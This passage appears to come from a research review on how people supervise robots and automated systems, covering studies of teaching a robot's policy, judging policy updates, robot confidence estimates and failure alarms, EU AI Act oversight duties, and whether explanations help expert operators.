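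The teaching program keeps many guesses about what the learner thinks the rewards are. When she sees a demonstration or answers a test question, the program gives more weight to the guesses that fit the new information and less to the others. It uses these guesses to predict what she expects the robot to do, then picks demonstrations that would usefully surprise her. If she gets a question wrong, it shows her the right answer and a simpler demonstration of the same point, then tests her again.

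The researchers recruited 206 people online and compared three forms of teaching, with 68 people in each group after exclusions. One group saw only demonstrations that the program had chosen in advance, another also took tests and saw the right answers, and the third received the full treatment with extra demonstrations and tests. All three had the same median number of demonstrations and tests. Participants then predicted the robot's path in new situations, and the researchers measured regret:

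regret = reward for the best path − reward for the predicted path

Average regret was 0.42 with demonstrations alone, 0.29 with tests and answers, and 0.24 with the full treatment. Regret was 43% lower with the full treatment than with demonstrations alone, a significant difference (p = 0.027), but the group given tests and answers did not differ significantly from either of the others. Most of the benefit came from the harder of two tasks, in which a robot could save energy by fetching a skateboard.

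Participants didn't feel the difference. Ratings of their own understanding were about the same in all three groups.

The study had no physical robot or domain experts, and it replaced the mud and other objects with coloured shapes so that participants could not use what they already knew. The robots always acted optimally for rewards that the researchers had chosen, so people who did well had learned the robot's goals. A trained neural network can depart from its goals in ways that nobody could predict from the rewards, and a supervisor has to take over when it does.

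### Explaining and correcting mistakes

School pupils often remember a lesson better if they explain their reasoning or correct someone else's mistake. Narayan tested whether doing this also helps people learn a robot's policy, using a package-delivery robot and the skateboard task. All 39 online participants saw the same demonstrations, but three groups answered the test questions differently. A control group of 14 predicted the robot's path. A group of 13 did the same and explained their answer. The remaining 12 saw a wrong path, explained what was wrong with it, and then gave and explained the right one. The wrong paths came from common mistakes in Lee and colleagues' data.

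Thirty participants returned a day or so later for a second test. The control group's scores had fallen slightly, while the other two groups' scores had risen. Narayan's abstract presents this as evidence that explaining and correcting mistakes improve retention. But the groups did not differ significantly in how much their scores changed (p = 0.59 for correct answers and p = 0.23 for regret), and the data supported none of the thesis's six hypotheses. Only 8 of the 13 people in the group that explained their answers returned, so dropouts may also have affected the trend.

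The study was too small to show that the technique doesn't work. Narayan estimates that 20 to 40 people per group would be needed. The study's more useful finding may be how participants reasoned. Of the 25 who wrote explanations, 15 mostly wrote about costs and rewards, as Lee and colleagues' teaching program assumes, and only two mostly copied earlier demonstrations.

In early trials, people often rated a test as more informative when it confirmed what they already believed. Choosing lessons by these ratings is therefore a problem, because a supervisor's false beliefs most need attention.

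### When the policy changes

Suppose that Ana, who caught eight of her robot's ten errors in 100 situations, has learned where it tends to fail. An update then fixes those eight errors but introduces four new ones in situations the robot used to handle, so it is now right in 94 situations instead of 90. If Ana keeps taking over in the same places, she will interrupt good work and miss all six remaining errors. Even if every takeover ends well, the number of good outcomes falls from 98 to 94, so Ana and the robot together do worse after the update although the robot alone does better.

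Ana therefore has to recalibrate her trust after every update, which requires knowing what has changed. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat tested whether people can at least tell if an update has helped. They analysed data from 280 online participants who supervised an agent that collected coloured balls and avoided lava in a grid. In each of five rounds, people watched the agent and corrected its actions. The system then proposed whichever of several already trained policies best matched the corrections. The researchers told participants that updates could make the agent better or worse.

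One group received the new policy automatically and saw no demonstration. The others watched the old and new policies side by side and chose which to keep. They saw both policies on the board where they had given feedback, a random board, or the board where the policies' scores differed most. The researchers scored each choice on the feedback board and on average over 18 boards.

| | Feedback board | Board with the largest difference |
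|---|---|---|
| Harmful updates: chose the better policy over the 18 boards | 42.0% | 72.7% |
| Helpful updates: chose the better policy for the feedback board | 89.8% | 77.7% |
| Average satisfaction with the demonstrations | 4.98 | 4.90 |

People who saw the feedback board accepted 58% of the harmful updates. They could see that the agent no longer made the mistake they had corrected, but not what else had changed. Yet they were about as satisfied as people who saw the most revealing board, and more of them felt that the demonstrations showed how their feedback had changed the agent.

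At the end, participants chose whether to play a round for a bonus themselves or let the agent play it. This measured actual reliance, but only once per person. People who had seen the most revealing boards let the agent play more often than those who had seen random boards, but the difference from the other two groups was not quite significant. Only among people who had seen the most revealing boards did those who relied on the agent have significantly better agents than those who didn't (p = 0.006). This suggests that their reliance was better calibrated. However, the study had no physical robot or domain experts.

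Finding the most revealing board requires a score for every outcome, which designers of a surgical robot might not have. Showing people only the board with the largest difference can also mislead them. If an update gains 1 point on each of 17 boards and loses 10 points on the last, it is better on average, but people would see only the loss and probably reject the update. A surgeon might be right to reject it if the loss meant a cut artery. *I Don't Think So* (2021) describes a related method that builds video summaries from moments at which two agents disagree. Showing several such moments would give a more balanced picture than showing one board.

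Takeovers can lead to updates in the robot's policy. The survey *No Free Checker* (2026) describes Sirius, a system in which an operator takes over from a physical robot in difficult situations and the recordings help train the next version of its policy. The operator's judgement therefore affects what the robot learns as well as its immediate behaviour.

That judgement can be poor even among people with relevant skills. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people familiar with controlling robots remotely were asked to supervise learned policies on three simulated tasks while the policies were still training. They tended to take over when the robot stopped making progress. The researchers compared each correction with the robot's own action, using value estimates from a fully trained policy. The person's action was rated better in only 51.8% to 69.9% of cases, depending on the task or participant. A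 policy trained to copy every correction would therefore learn many actions that were no better than its own.

A fall in takeovers after an update doesn't show that the update worked, either. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out that fewer interventions don't necessarily mean improvement if failures increase. The robot may have become better, or Ana may not yet have learned where the new version fails. The survey recommends recording both the movement the policy proposed and the one the operator made, so that someone can later check what the robot was about to do when the operator stopped it.

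## Does it help when a robot shows its limits or its confidence?

Ana learned where her robot tends to fail by watching it, and then an update made much of that knowledge wrong. A robot that showed its weak points could spare her some of this work. Some weak points are fixed limits, such as an arm that reaches only 80 centimetres, a gripper that lifts only 2 kilograms, or a policy that was never trained on wet floors. A designer can state these once, because they stay true until someone changes the robot. Confidence concerns the present situation, such as whether this grasp of this cup will hold, so the robot has to keep estimating it.

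A supervisor needs to know both the robot's limits and its confidence, because a cup can slip even when it is well within the robot's reach and payload. Conditions the robot wasn't trained for are harder to state than reach or payload because no designer can list them all, so the robot also needs some way to detect unfamiliar situations.

### Showing what a robot can reach

A robot arm's reach is a convenient limit to test because the arm's geometry determines it exactly. In *Show Me What You Can Do* (Gao, Yuan and colleagues, 2021), 202 online participants watched a simulated arm make four movements, marked the points they thought it could reach, and then cleared a table with it. They did this with three different arms.

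One group saw movements that a program had chosen to correct likely misjudgements. The program is based on the assumption that people consider a point reachable if the robot's hand has passed near it, so it sends the hand through reachable areas that people would otherwise probably think were out of reach. A second group saw short, efficient movements. A third saw the hand wander from one unvisited point to another.

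The researchers scored people's estimates by overlap:

overlap = points both reachable and marked / points either reachable or marked

If the arm can reach 20 points and a person marks 20, 15 of them correctly, the overlap is 15/25, or 0.6. Average overlap was 65% higher with the chosen movements than with the efficient ones and 32% higher than with the wandering ones.

The person and the robot cleared the table by taking turns picking up four objects, two of which the robot couldn't reach. The team earned the most if the person picked up those two, so the reward partly measured whether people relied on the robot for the right objects. Teams earned more after the chosen movements than after the efficient ones (p < 0.001), but not significantly more than after the wandering ones.

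People tended to rate the robot higher after the efficient movements than after the wandering ones, although they had learned more about its reach from the wandering ones. How far people said they could rely on the robot was almost uncorrelated with how well they relied on it during the task (r = 0.019).

The study had no learned policy, physical robot or domain experts. It also didn't test the simplest display, a line on the table around the area the arm can reach.

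*Explainable OOHRI* (Wang, Kari and Abtahi, 2026) describes X-OOHRI, an augmented reality display that shows virtual copies of the objects around a robot. Menus and colours show what the robot can do with each object, and tags explain its constraints. A vision-language model encodes the objects' properties and the robot's limits, so the system can generate explanations on the spot. The system was also connected to a physical robot. In the user study, participants gave commands effectively, formed accurate ideas of the robot's limitations, and worked with the robot to resolve problems.

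These findings concern understanding and giving commands rather than knowing when to take over. The display also depends on what the model infers about each object. If the model mistakes a full jug for an empty one, the display could show the jug as liftable when it is too heavy for the robot.

### Estimating confidence

A learned policy doesn't usually come with a usable estimate of its chance of failing, so engineers have to add one. They can train several copies of the policy and check whether the copies choose similar actions. Copies trained on the same demonstrations in a different order tend to do so in familiar situations, where the data determined what to do, but their actions often differ in unfamiliar situations, where each copy has to extrapolate.

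Disagreement between copies differs from variation within one policy. A policy might pick up a cup with the left gripper half the time and the right gripper the other half. If every copy shows the same split, the copies agree, and the variation probably means that either gripper works.

Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, apply this idea to policies that can do many tasks and that generate movements by flow matching. Such a policy starts with random numbers and adjusts them in small steps until they form a sequence of movements. At each step, the network outputs a velocity, which gives the direction and size of the next adjustment. The researchers run two copies and compare their velocities, v₁ and v₂, at the same points:

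disagreement = average of [s / (1 − s)] × ‖v₁ − v₂‖²

The variable s runs from 0 (the random numbers) to 1 (the finished movements). A difference at s = 0.5 has a weight of 1, while the same difference at s = 0.9, the last of ten steps, has a weight of 9. These weights come from a proof that relates differences in velocity to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The score therefore approximates how differently the two copies would choose their movements.

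The researchers tested three policies on ten long tasks in simulation. They ranked the tasks by disagreement at the start and by success rate, then correlated the two rankings. A value of −1 would mean that success always fell as disagreement rose. The correlations for the three policies were −0.71, −0.53 and −0.44. Variation within a single policy was less informative, with correlations of −0.31 and −0.14 for two of the policies. The third had a correlation of +0.29, so it tended to do better on tasks where its movements varied more.

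A rank correlation shows that harder tasks tend to get higher scores. It doesn't show how likely failure is at a given score, and because it compares whole tasks, it can't show which attempt at a task will fail. As Römer and colleagues acknowledge, a task can also look simple at the start but involve difficult contact later.

To detect individual failures, they calculated the score throughout each attempt. They set the alarm threshold using only successful attempts, 20 per task in simulation and 10 on a physical arm, so that few of those attempts would have triggered it. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of failures that triggered the alarm and the share of successes that did not. Guessing would give 50%. The alarm reached 79% on simulated household tasks with disturbances, 73% on the physical arm and 64% on a simple pushing task, averaging 72%.

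The alarm stayed silent in 81% of successful attempts. If that figure covers the same trials as the 72%, the alarm caught about 63% of failures, which corresponds to a d′ of about 1.2. This is much higher than Ben's 0 but far below Ana's 2.85. On the physical arm, using four copies instead of two raised balanced accuracy from 73% to 78%, but four copies took about 2.5 times as long as the original policy to choose an action, while two took 1.5 times as long.

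Engineers can also measure how much the current situation differs from the training data, for instance by training a second network to recognise familiar camera images. But an unfamiliar scene isn't necessarily difficult, and a robot may stack bowls well with a new pan in the background. In Römer and colleagues' tests, two detectors of this type raised false alarms in 42% and 46% of successful attempts, far more often than the disagreement score did.

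A third option is to use a probe, a small classifier trained to read something specific from the network's internal signals. Yang and Mokalla, in *Interpretable Signals Reveal Failure-Relevant Representations in Vision-Language-Action Models*, recorded these internal signals while π0.5 attempted simulated LIBERO tasks. One probe read the direction of movement, and its confidence was the strongest of the failure signals they examined. A probe for the gripper's state gave a weaker signal. They summarised the signals over whole attempts, so their result doesn't show that a warning would arrive in time for anyone to act on it.

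### When a takeover is worth it

Even a perfect estimate of the robot's chance of failing doesn't settle whether to step in, because that also depends on what a failure and a takeover would cost. An expert should take over when:

probability of failure × cost of failure > cost of takeover

Suppose a failed stitch carries a loss of 50 and a takeover a loss of 2, in the same unit. The threshold for taking over is then a 2/50, or 4%, chance of failure. If the robot displays a 2% chance, the expected loss from letting it continue is 0.02 × 50 = 1, so the surgeon leaves it alone. But if the true chance is 10%, following the display gives her an expected loss of 5, compared with 2 for taking over.

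With these costs, the opposite mistake, underconfidence, does less harm. If the robot reports a 10% chance of failure when the true chance is 2%, she takes over at a cost of 2, although leaving the robot in control has an expected cost of only 1. The underconfident report therefore adds 1 to her expected cost, while the overconfident one adds 3. A report of 20% when the true chance is 10% adds nothing, because she would take over either way.

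The rule assumes that a takeover always prevents the failure. If the surgeon has been looking elsewhere and can save only half of the stitches that would have failed, a takeover is worth half as much and the threshold doubles to 8%. The threshold also depends on the task. If a dropped towel costs 5 and a takeover still costs 2, the threshold is 40%. A fixed alarm level therefore reflects somebody's view of these costs, while a displayed probability lets the expert apply her own.

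To use this rule, she needs an estimate that has both discriminability and calibration. *Improving Robot Proficiency Self Assessment via Meta Assessment*, by Cao, Crandall and Goodrich, measures the two separately. Discriminability is how well the estimate separates attempts that will fail from attempts that will succeed. Calibration is whether a reported 10% means that about one attempt in ten fails. A robot that fails in 10% of situations and reports 10% every time is perfectly calibrated, but its reports would not help Ben tell which attempts will fail. Another robot might give every failing attempt a higher number than every successful one but make all the numbers far too low. An expert who took those numbers literally would miss failures that the robot had correctly rated as riskier.

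Pagliarani and colleagues recommend checking confidence estimates against observed accuracy. For the surgeon's robot, a team could collect 50 situations in which it reported a 2% chance of failure. If the reports are accurate, about one attempt should fail. If the true chance is 10%, about five should fail, and the chance of seeing one failure or none is only about 3%. So 50 situations are usually enough to expose an error of this size. The team would want to test on tissue samples rather than patients.

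### An alarm on a surgical robot

Thompson, Koe and colleagues (2025), in *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification*, tested an alarm on a physical surgical robot, the da Vinci Research Kit. A learned policy pulled pieces of chicken and beef into a desired shape. The researchers had trained five copies of the policy in simulation, on a soft box. At each step, every copy produced a movement, the robot carried out the average, and the spread of the five movements measured the copies' disagreement.

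The amount of disagreement turned out to be a poor sign of whether an attempt would succeed. A much better sign was how the disagreement changed at the start:

change = disagreement after the first step − disagreement before it

Disagreement usually fell more sharply in successful attempts than in failed ones. The researchers used 30 attempts to choose how far it had to fall for the robot to continue alone. If it fell by less, the system asked a person to finish the task by remote control.

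They also tried a method that needs less computation, which randomly switches off parts of a single network to get a range of answers. This made the policy fail all ten of its easy trials, whereas the five copies together succeeded in 20 out of 20.

In the main test, the robot alone failed 21 of 40 new attempts. The researchers compared alarms based on disagreement about position, about rotation, and about either.

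| Alarm based on | Failures caught (of 21) | Needless requests (of 19) |
|---|---|---|
| Position | 19 | 4 |
| Rotation | 19 | 8 |
| Either | 20 | 9 |

With the position alarm and human takeovers, failures fell from 52.5% of attempts to 5%. The robot still worked alone in 15 of the 19 attempts it could manage, so the person did not take over every time.

Using both measures would catch one more failure but add five more needless requests. Thompson and colleagues count a needless request as harmful only if it distracts the person and causes a failure elsewhere. By that standard, using both measures is better if fewer than one in five needless requests causes such a failure. The numbers are small, and another 40 attempts could easily change this comparison.

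The position alarm looks very reliable partly because the robot failed so often. Of the alarm's 23 requests, 19 were necessary. If the robot failed in only 10% of attempts and the alarm worked equally well, 100 attempts would produce about 9 necessary requests and 19 unnecessary ones. A surgeon might start to ignore the requests if two in three were false alarms.

The thresholds did not always carry over to a new task either. In a two-handed task where a person controlled one arm and the policy controlled the other, only one of ten attempts needed a takeover. The rotation alarm went off only for that takeover, but the position alarm went off seven times.

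This is rare evidence from a learned policy on a physical robot, but it concerns the alarm rather than how people responded to it. A person took over whenever the system signaled for a takeover, and Thompson and colleagues did not measure trust or reliance. They also do not describe the operators as surgeons.

### Whether people follow a robot's reports

In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022) tested what people do when a robot reports its own estimate of how well it will perform. Their 155 online participants guided a simulated robot across a partly hidden map and could switch at any time between driving it themselves and letting it drive itself. The task ended if the robot fell into a crater, and debris could knock it off course when it was driving itself.

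Before some tasks, the robot rated its confidence in one sentence, from "very bad" to "very good". For some participants, this rating came from 100 simulated attempts at the same map, while for others the researchers picked it at random. Everyone also completed tasks without seeing a rating.

The researchers measured reliance by comparing how many moves each partner made:

control = (robot's moves − person's moves) / all moves

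If the robot makes 24 moves and the person makes 6, control is 0.6. People drove more themselves after "bad" and "very bad" reports and less after "good" and "very good" ones. They failed significantly less often with accurate reports than with none (p < 0.0001), though this may have been partly because they abandoned more tasks when they saw a report.

People tended to follow the reports whether or not the reports were accurate. A confidence display can therefore change how much people rely on a robot even when the display contains no information.

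Ratings of trust changed much less than behaviour did. Accurate reports did not significantly increase how capable (p = 0.06) or reliable (p = 0.25) people thought the robot was. How well the robot drove had a large effect on both ratings. However, *I'm Confident This Will End Poorly*, a later paper by the same researchers, says that reports increased both trust and performance in an online navigation study.

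In the first study, participants lost 5 points for a failure and 0.1 for each move they made themselves. Driving 30 squares by hand used up 3 points, so it was worthwhile only if the robot had more than a 60% chance of failing. Driving just ten risky squares used up 1 point, which lowered that threshold to 20%. Five verbal ratings may be enough for choices like these, but they would be little use to the surgeon with a 4% threshold, because "very good" could easily describe a failure risk of either 2% or 10%.

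The robot planned its actions from a model of the map instead of using a learned policy, and the study included no physical robot or domain experts. The forecasts were easier to get right than they would be for a learned policy because the researchers could simulate each task before it began.

### What EU law requires

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires providers of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk to give the organisations using them instructions that describe each system's capabilities and limitations, including its accuracy and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy or create risks. Article 14 requires a design that lets the people overseeing the system understand its relevant capacities and limitations, monitor it for anomalies, remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, and override or stop it. Neither article specifically requires a live estimate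 of confidence. These duties do not apply yet. Amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The later date is for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

### Explaining a failure afterwards

*Metrics for Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment and Communication of Proficiency in Human-Robot Teams* points out that a robot can communicate its proficiency before, during or after a task. An explanation given after a failure comes too late to prevent it, but may help a person fix the problem and decide whether to let the robot try again.

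Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021), in *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, studied the first of these. Seventy online participants watched a simulated robot fail to move objects such as a milk carton from a table to a kitchen counter. They had to identify the cause and suggest a solution, first for six failures without explanations and then for 12 more. In the second part, one group still saw no explanation, and four groups saw different ones:

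- the failed action, as in "Robot could not find the object";
- the failed action and its context, such as the object being hidden from view;
- the failed action and the last successful one;
- all three.

People who learned the context improved more at identifying causes than people who saw no explanation (p = 0.001) or only actions (p = 0.014), and more at finding solutions than people who saw no explanation (p = 0.007). The full explanation was particularly useful for internal faults, which people couldn't see in the scene. If a robot stops in front of a visible carton, "could not find the object" adds little to what the person already knows.

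The researchers wrote these explanations by hand. They then trained a network to generate the full type and tested it in a simulated office with 41 participants. Its explanations helped people identify causes (p < 0.001), but the evidence that they helped people find solutions was weaker (p = 0.06). Das and colleagues conclude that the generated explanations worked as well as the handwritten ones, but with only 12 to 15 people per group, the study could have missed a real difference. The researchers also trained ten versions of the network and picked the one that did best on the same 12 office failures that participants later saw, so it might do worse on new failures.

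The researchers deliberately recruited people who were not experts in robotics, and they used no physical robot. The robot followed a sequence of separate actions, such as detecting an object and then grasping it, and the software recorded which action had failed. The researchers had listed the six possible causes of failure in advance. A vision-language-action model that turns images directly into movements may have no record of which action failed, so its designers would have to work out what went wrong before they could explain it.

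The study measured whether people could diagnose a failure, which is a form of understanding. Participants didn't repair a robot or decide whether to rely on it again. An explanation could improve decisions about reliance if a person learned that the robot can't find hidden objects and then relied on it only for objects in plain view. But an explanation could also make a person too willing to let the robot try again. If the robot says it dropped a cup because the handle was wet, and the real cause is a loose finger in the gripper, she will dry the next cup and hand it over without fixing the finger.

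## Does skill at the task make explanations more useful?

Skill at the task could make explanations more useful or less. An expert can judge whether a stated reason is plausible, so an explanation should help her more than it helps a novice. For example, if a robot reports that it dropped a cup because the handle was wet, someone who has repaired many grippers might still check the fingers. But an expert may already know what a competent robot will do next, and then reading an explanation only takes up her time.

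Either prediction could be right, depending on the situation. If an explanation always corrects a wrong expectation, reading it saves time when:

chance of a wrong expectation × time lost by acting on it > time spent reading

In an invented example, a builder works with a robot that fetches materials. Whenever she guesses wrongly what it is about to fetch, she wastes 30 seconds fetching the same thing. A novice guesses wrongly one time in ten, so reading a status message saves her 3 seconds on average. If the message takes 2 seconds to read, she gains 1 second overall. A skilled builder guesses wrongly only one time in fifty, so the message saves her 0.6 seconds on average and she loses 1.4 seconds overall. An explanation that took 5 seconds to read would slow them both down.

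The answer changes if mistakes waste more time. If each wrong guess wasted ten minutes, even the skilled builder would save 12 seconds on average, enough to justify the longer explanation. The answer also changes if the robot often does things that skilled builders don't expect.

### Building a house with a robot partner

*The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, 2022) found a similar pattern in Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and build with blocks. A person and a simulated robot had to build a house from 89 pieces as quickly as possible. The robot could gather wood and stone and make tools, but only the person could build. The robot's policy consisted of small decision trees. One predicted whether the person was building, chopping or crafting, and another used that prediction to choose the robot's next action.

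The researchers compared three displays, all showing the game from the robot's point of view. The first added no explanation, the second added short status messages such as "Chop Birch Wood", and the third added the decision trees with the current path highlighted.

In the first experiment, 48 people watched about ten minutes of play with each display. Every two minutes the game disappeared and they answered questions testing their situation awareness, meaning how well they understood what was happening, why the robot acted as it did, and what it would do next.

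The second experiment had 30 participants, all with at least 20 hours of Minecraft experience. Each built the house alone and then three times with the robot, once with each display. The researchers told participants that there were three different robots, but all three had the same policy. The solo building times fell into two clusters, so the researchers called the 17 faster players experts and the 13 slower ones novices.

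| Compared with no explanation | Understanding the robot while watching | Predicting the robot while watching | Building time, slower players | Building time, faster players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status messages | Better | No significant difference | Shorter | Longer (both displays combined) |
| Decision trees | Better | Better | No significant difference | Longer (both displays combined) |

People understood the robot best with the decision trees when they had nothing else to do. But when the slower players had a house to build, they finished sooner with the status messages than with the trees. Earlier quizzes that favoured decision trees also gave people time to study them, so their results may overstate how useful a tree would be to someone at work.

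The faster players took longer with explanations than without. They were also slower when the display showed both the robot's policy and its guess about what they were doing. Paleja and colleagues suggest that the robot already behaved much as skilled players expected, so reading about it slowed them more than it helped. This is plausible because the researchers had adjusted the policy in a pilot study to make the robot highly cooperative.

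Participants rated the robot as more intelligent and a better teammate when they could see its decision trees, and the faster and slower players gave similar ratings. Among the 15 people whose displays covered only the robot's own policy, the tree also increased trust. A designer who relied on these ratings would probably have given the skilled players a display that slowed them down.

The difference between novices and experts is still uncertain. Paleja and colleagues divided the participants after seeing their solo building times and tested two small groups separately. Their experts were fast players aged 18 to 23, not professionals. The researchers wrote the policy's trees by hand as a substitute for trees that a robot might learn, and they used no physical robot.

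The experiment also measured completion time instead of reliance. The robot's actions were always meant to help, and nobody had to stop it from doing damage. The study is therefore a reasonable test of how much explanations slow an expert down, but a poor test of their main potential benefit, which is helping her notice that something is about to go wrong.

### Navigators who had time to look

Ship navigators seem to gain more from explanations, at least when they are not in a hurry. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024) asked 34 navigators to interpret information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. The study used 16 traffic situations of varying complexity and four levels of transparency, which differed in how much the displays showed of the system's decisions,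 planned actions, reasoning and input data.

More transparency improved the navigators' situation awareness without increasing their mental workload. Complex traffic generally made the situation harder to understand, but with more transparency, navigators understood the system's reasoning well even then. But when the display included that reasoning, they took longer to work out what the system had decided and what it planned to do. Van de Merwe and colleagues therefore advise caution in applying these results where time is short.

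The display's users helped design it. According to the dissertation *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, the project began with observations and interviews of 11 navigators, and five navigators took part in workshops to develop the interface. This may be one reason the extra information didn't add to the workload.

The study used real domain experts but no physical ship, and van de Merwe and colleagues call the system autonomous without presenting it as a learned policy. They measured the navigators' understanding and how long it took, but not whether the navigators would have taken over at the right moment. A few extra seconds spent reading a plan matter little if the other ship is still far away, but a navigator with only a few seconds left to turn would be better off seeing just the planned course.

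### Nuclear crews with a second thing to watch

Skilled operators also have limited attention, even when they have plenty of time. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments with licensed crews in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. The first two involved automation of individual parts of the plant, such as controllers and safety interlocks. In the third, an automated agent carried out operating procedures for the whole plant. This was conventional automation, not a learned policy.

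Transparency helped in the first two experiments but not in the third. According to the review *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022), the transparent version in the first two showed automatic activity next to the component concerned, along with more detailed displays and spoken messages. Operators using it found the task less complex, responded faster to problems, and detected more deviations from normal operation. In the second experiment, they also rated their own situation awareness higher when the spoken messages included the cause of an equipment failure as well as what had failed. However, the review warns that such ratings may reflect confidence more than awareness.

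In the third experiment, the agent performed a cold start-up of the plant. Two extra displays showed what the agent was doing, what it had done and what it still had to do. The operators reported no extra workload, but the displays did not improve their situation awareness or performance. They detected fewer deviations and checked the plant less often when they had the displays.

There are at least two possible reasons. The operators may have watched the agent's displays instead of the plant, which would be a problem of attention. Or an orderly list of completed actions may have convinced them that the plant needed less checking, which would be overreliance. Moving the information next to the relevant equipment might solve the attention problem but could make overreliance worse.

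Experts still benefit from information about automation, because even a skilled pilot can't anticipate a function she doesn't know exists. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency in the Operation of Nuclear Plants*, discuss the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, which had an automatic function, MCAS, that could push its nose down. Emails between the developers of MCAS and the regulator show that they deliberately hid it from pilots.

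Few experiments show how common either result is among professionals. Only four of the 17 studies in van de Merwe and colleagues' review used people with the relevant skills, and two of those used drivers who only had to watch a self-driving car. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* also points out that experts often supervise automation and step in when necessary, whereas laboratory participants usually judge one piece of advice at a time. According to that paper, the studies with experts generally favour transparency, but the third nuclear experiment is a reason not to assume that this will hold for an agent that runs a whole task.

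### Drivers and their cars' explanations

A wrong explanation can make people think worse of a car that is driving well. In *What Did My Car Say?*, a driving simulation study with 232 people, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024) found that errors in the car's explanations made people less comfortable relying on it and less confident in its ability, even though it drove the same way.

A skilled driver might be more likely to notice such an error, but also better able to see that the driving was sound. Kaufman and colleagues measured expertise as one of several personal traits and did not set out to compare professional drivers with beginners. They kept the driving the same, so the study couldn't show whether explanations help people catch a learned policy's mistakes. It measured opinions about relying on the car, not actual takeovers.

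Explanations can also draw on expertise. In *Effects of Multimodal Explanations for Autonomous Driving on Driving Performance, Cognitive Load*, Kaufman, Costa and Kimani (2024) modelled an AI driving coach on how expert instructors teach performance driving. They divided 41 people into four groups that differed in whether the coach explained what to do or why, and in whether people heard or saw the explanations. The study tested teaching people to drive, so it provides little evidence on whether drivers would supervise a learned policy better.

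### What changed test pilots' trust

Within minutes, professionals can become more or less willing to let a machine act, even if their opinion of it hardly changes. *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) studied this in a two-seat aeroplane that could taxi, take off, cruise and land by itself while a pilot on board or on the ground supervised. Flight tests from 2021 to 2023 produced about 200 hours of data. Two test pilots and three engineers later reviewed recordings of the tests and estimated how much they had trusted the system at each moment, on a scale from 0 to 1, and how much trust they had needed to leave it in control.

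While the aeroplane was cruising, the pilots' trust rose slowly as they saw the system fly more smoothly and precisely than they did. Their experience with ordinary autopilots probably gave them a good opinion of the system from the start, but it may also have raised their expectations.

During take-off and landing, the main change was in the level of trust required, which was highest during landing. The pilot's hand hovered over the switch that would disengage the system. This fits the earlier rule for takeovers, because a failure near the ground would do much more harm than one at altitude.

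Pilots also took over for reasons unrelated to safety. On the ground, the system accelerated and braked more gently than a human pilot would, so pilots sometimes became impatient and taxied the aeroplane themselves. The engineers thought the system was working as designed.

The study is unusual in using a physical robot and professional supervisors, but it didn't vary transparency, so it can't show whether explanations would have affected trust. Ribbit, which makes the system, kept many details private, and it is unclear from the paper whether any of the autonomy was learned. Several of the paper's authors work for Ribbit. The participants gave their ratings from recordings, so they already knew how each flight had ended.

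The pilots became stressed and distrustful when the aeroplane's nose dipped suddenly just after take-off, even when the movement was safe. Knowing why the system did this might have kept them calmer, but they could hardly have read an explanation at that moment. They would have needed it before the flight, perhaps during the simulations that the team ran before each test.

### What specialists want to know

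People who understand a robot's software ask different questions from people who know its task. In *How experts explain motion planner output*, Brandão, Canal and colleagues surveyed specialists in motion planning, the software that works out how a robot should move from one position to another. The 29 who took part fully had a median of four years' experience, and most were doctoral students or academic researchers. The study covered classical planners, not learned policies, and collected only opinions.

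When the researchers asked what commonly causes failures and unexpected movements, the specialists mostly mentioned problems with the algorithm, such as running out of computing time or starting from a poor initial guess. When asked which explanations would be useful, they talked more about the scene. Many wanted to be told that an object was too close or the space too cluttered, or to see the problem in a picture.

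A surgeon or machine operator would presumably have even less use for details of the algorithm. "The space behind the clamp is too narrow" suggests something the user can do, unlike "the optimiser reached a local minimum". But a technician who has to prevent the failure from recurring may need the second explanation, so a single display may not suit both.

The specialists also wanted to know why a planner had taken so long and why it hadn't found a better path. Several said it isn't enough to report that two requirements conflict, such as reaching a shelf and avoiding a table, without explaining why. When asked why a planner might return one path when another was better, some said it could be chance. An honest explanation would then sometimes have to give chance as the reason, even if an expert expected a more purposeful one.

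### When good advice breaks the expert's rules

When a robot acts differently from how an expert would, its solution may be better than hers, and she can't use her own habits to judge whether it is.

People tend to reject good advice that breaks a rule they have learned. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which students steered a simulated ship with help from an automated aid. The students knew that they should normally turn right and pass behind the other ship. They followed the aid's advice 89% of the time when it told them to turn right, but only 63% of the time when it told them to turn left. Overall, they followed the aid less often than its accuracy warranted, and when they rejected its advice, they passed much closer to the other ship.

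In their own first experiment, Pharmer and colleagues changed the aid so that it also took the rules into account, and told 72 new students that it did. Compliance and safety were better than in the earlier experiment. They attribute this to greater transparency, but the aid's advice had also changed, so some of the improvement may have come from advice that broke the rules less often. In a second experiment, showing the aid's confidence brought no benefit.

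The revised aid gave each possible turn three penalties between 0 and 1: one for passing too close, one for delay and one for breaking the rules. It then recommended the turn with the lower total:

total penalty = closeness + delay + broken rules

Suppose turning right would incur penalties of 0.9 for closeness, 0.5 for delay and 0 for broken rules, a total of 1.4. Turning left would incur penalties of 0.1, 0.1 and 1, a total of 1.2, so the aid would recommend left. A navigator who saw only "turn left" might assume the aid had made a mistake. If she saw the three penalties, she would know that it had weighed the rule against a dangerously close pass.

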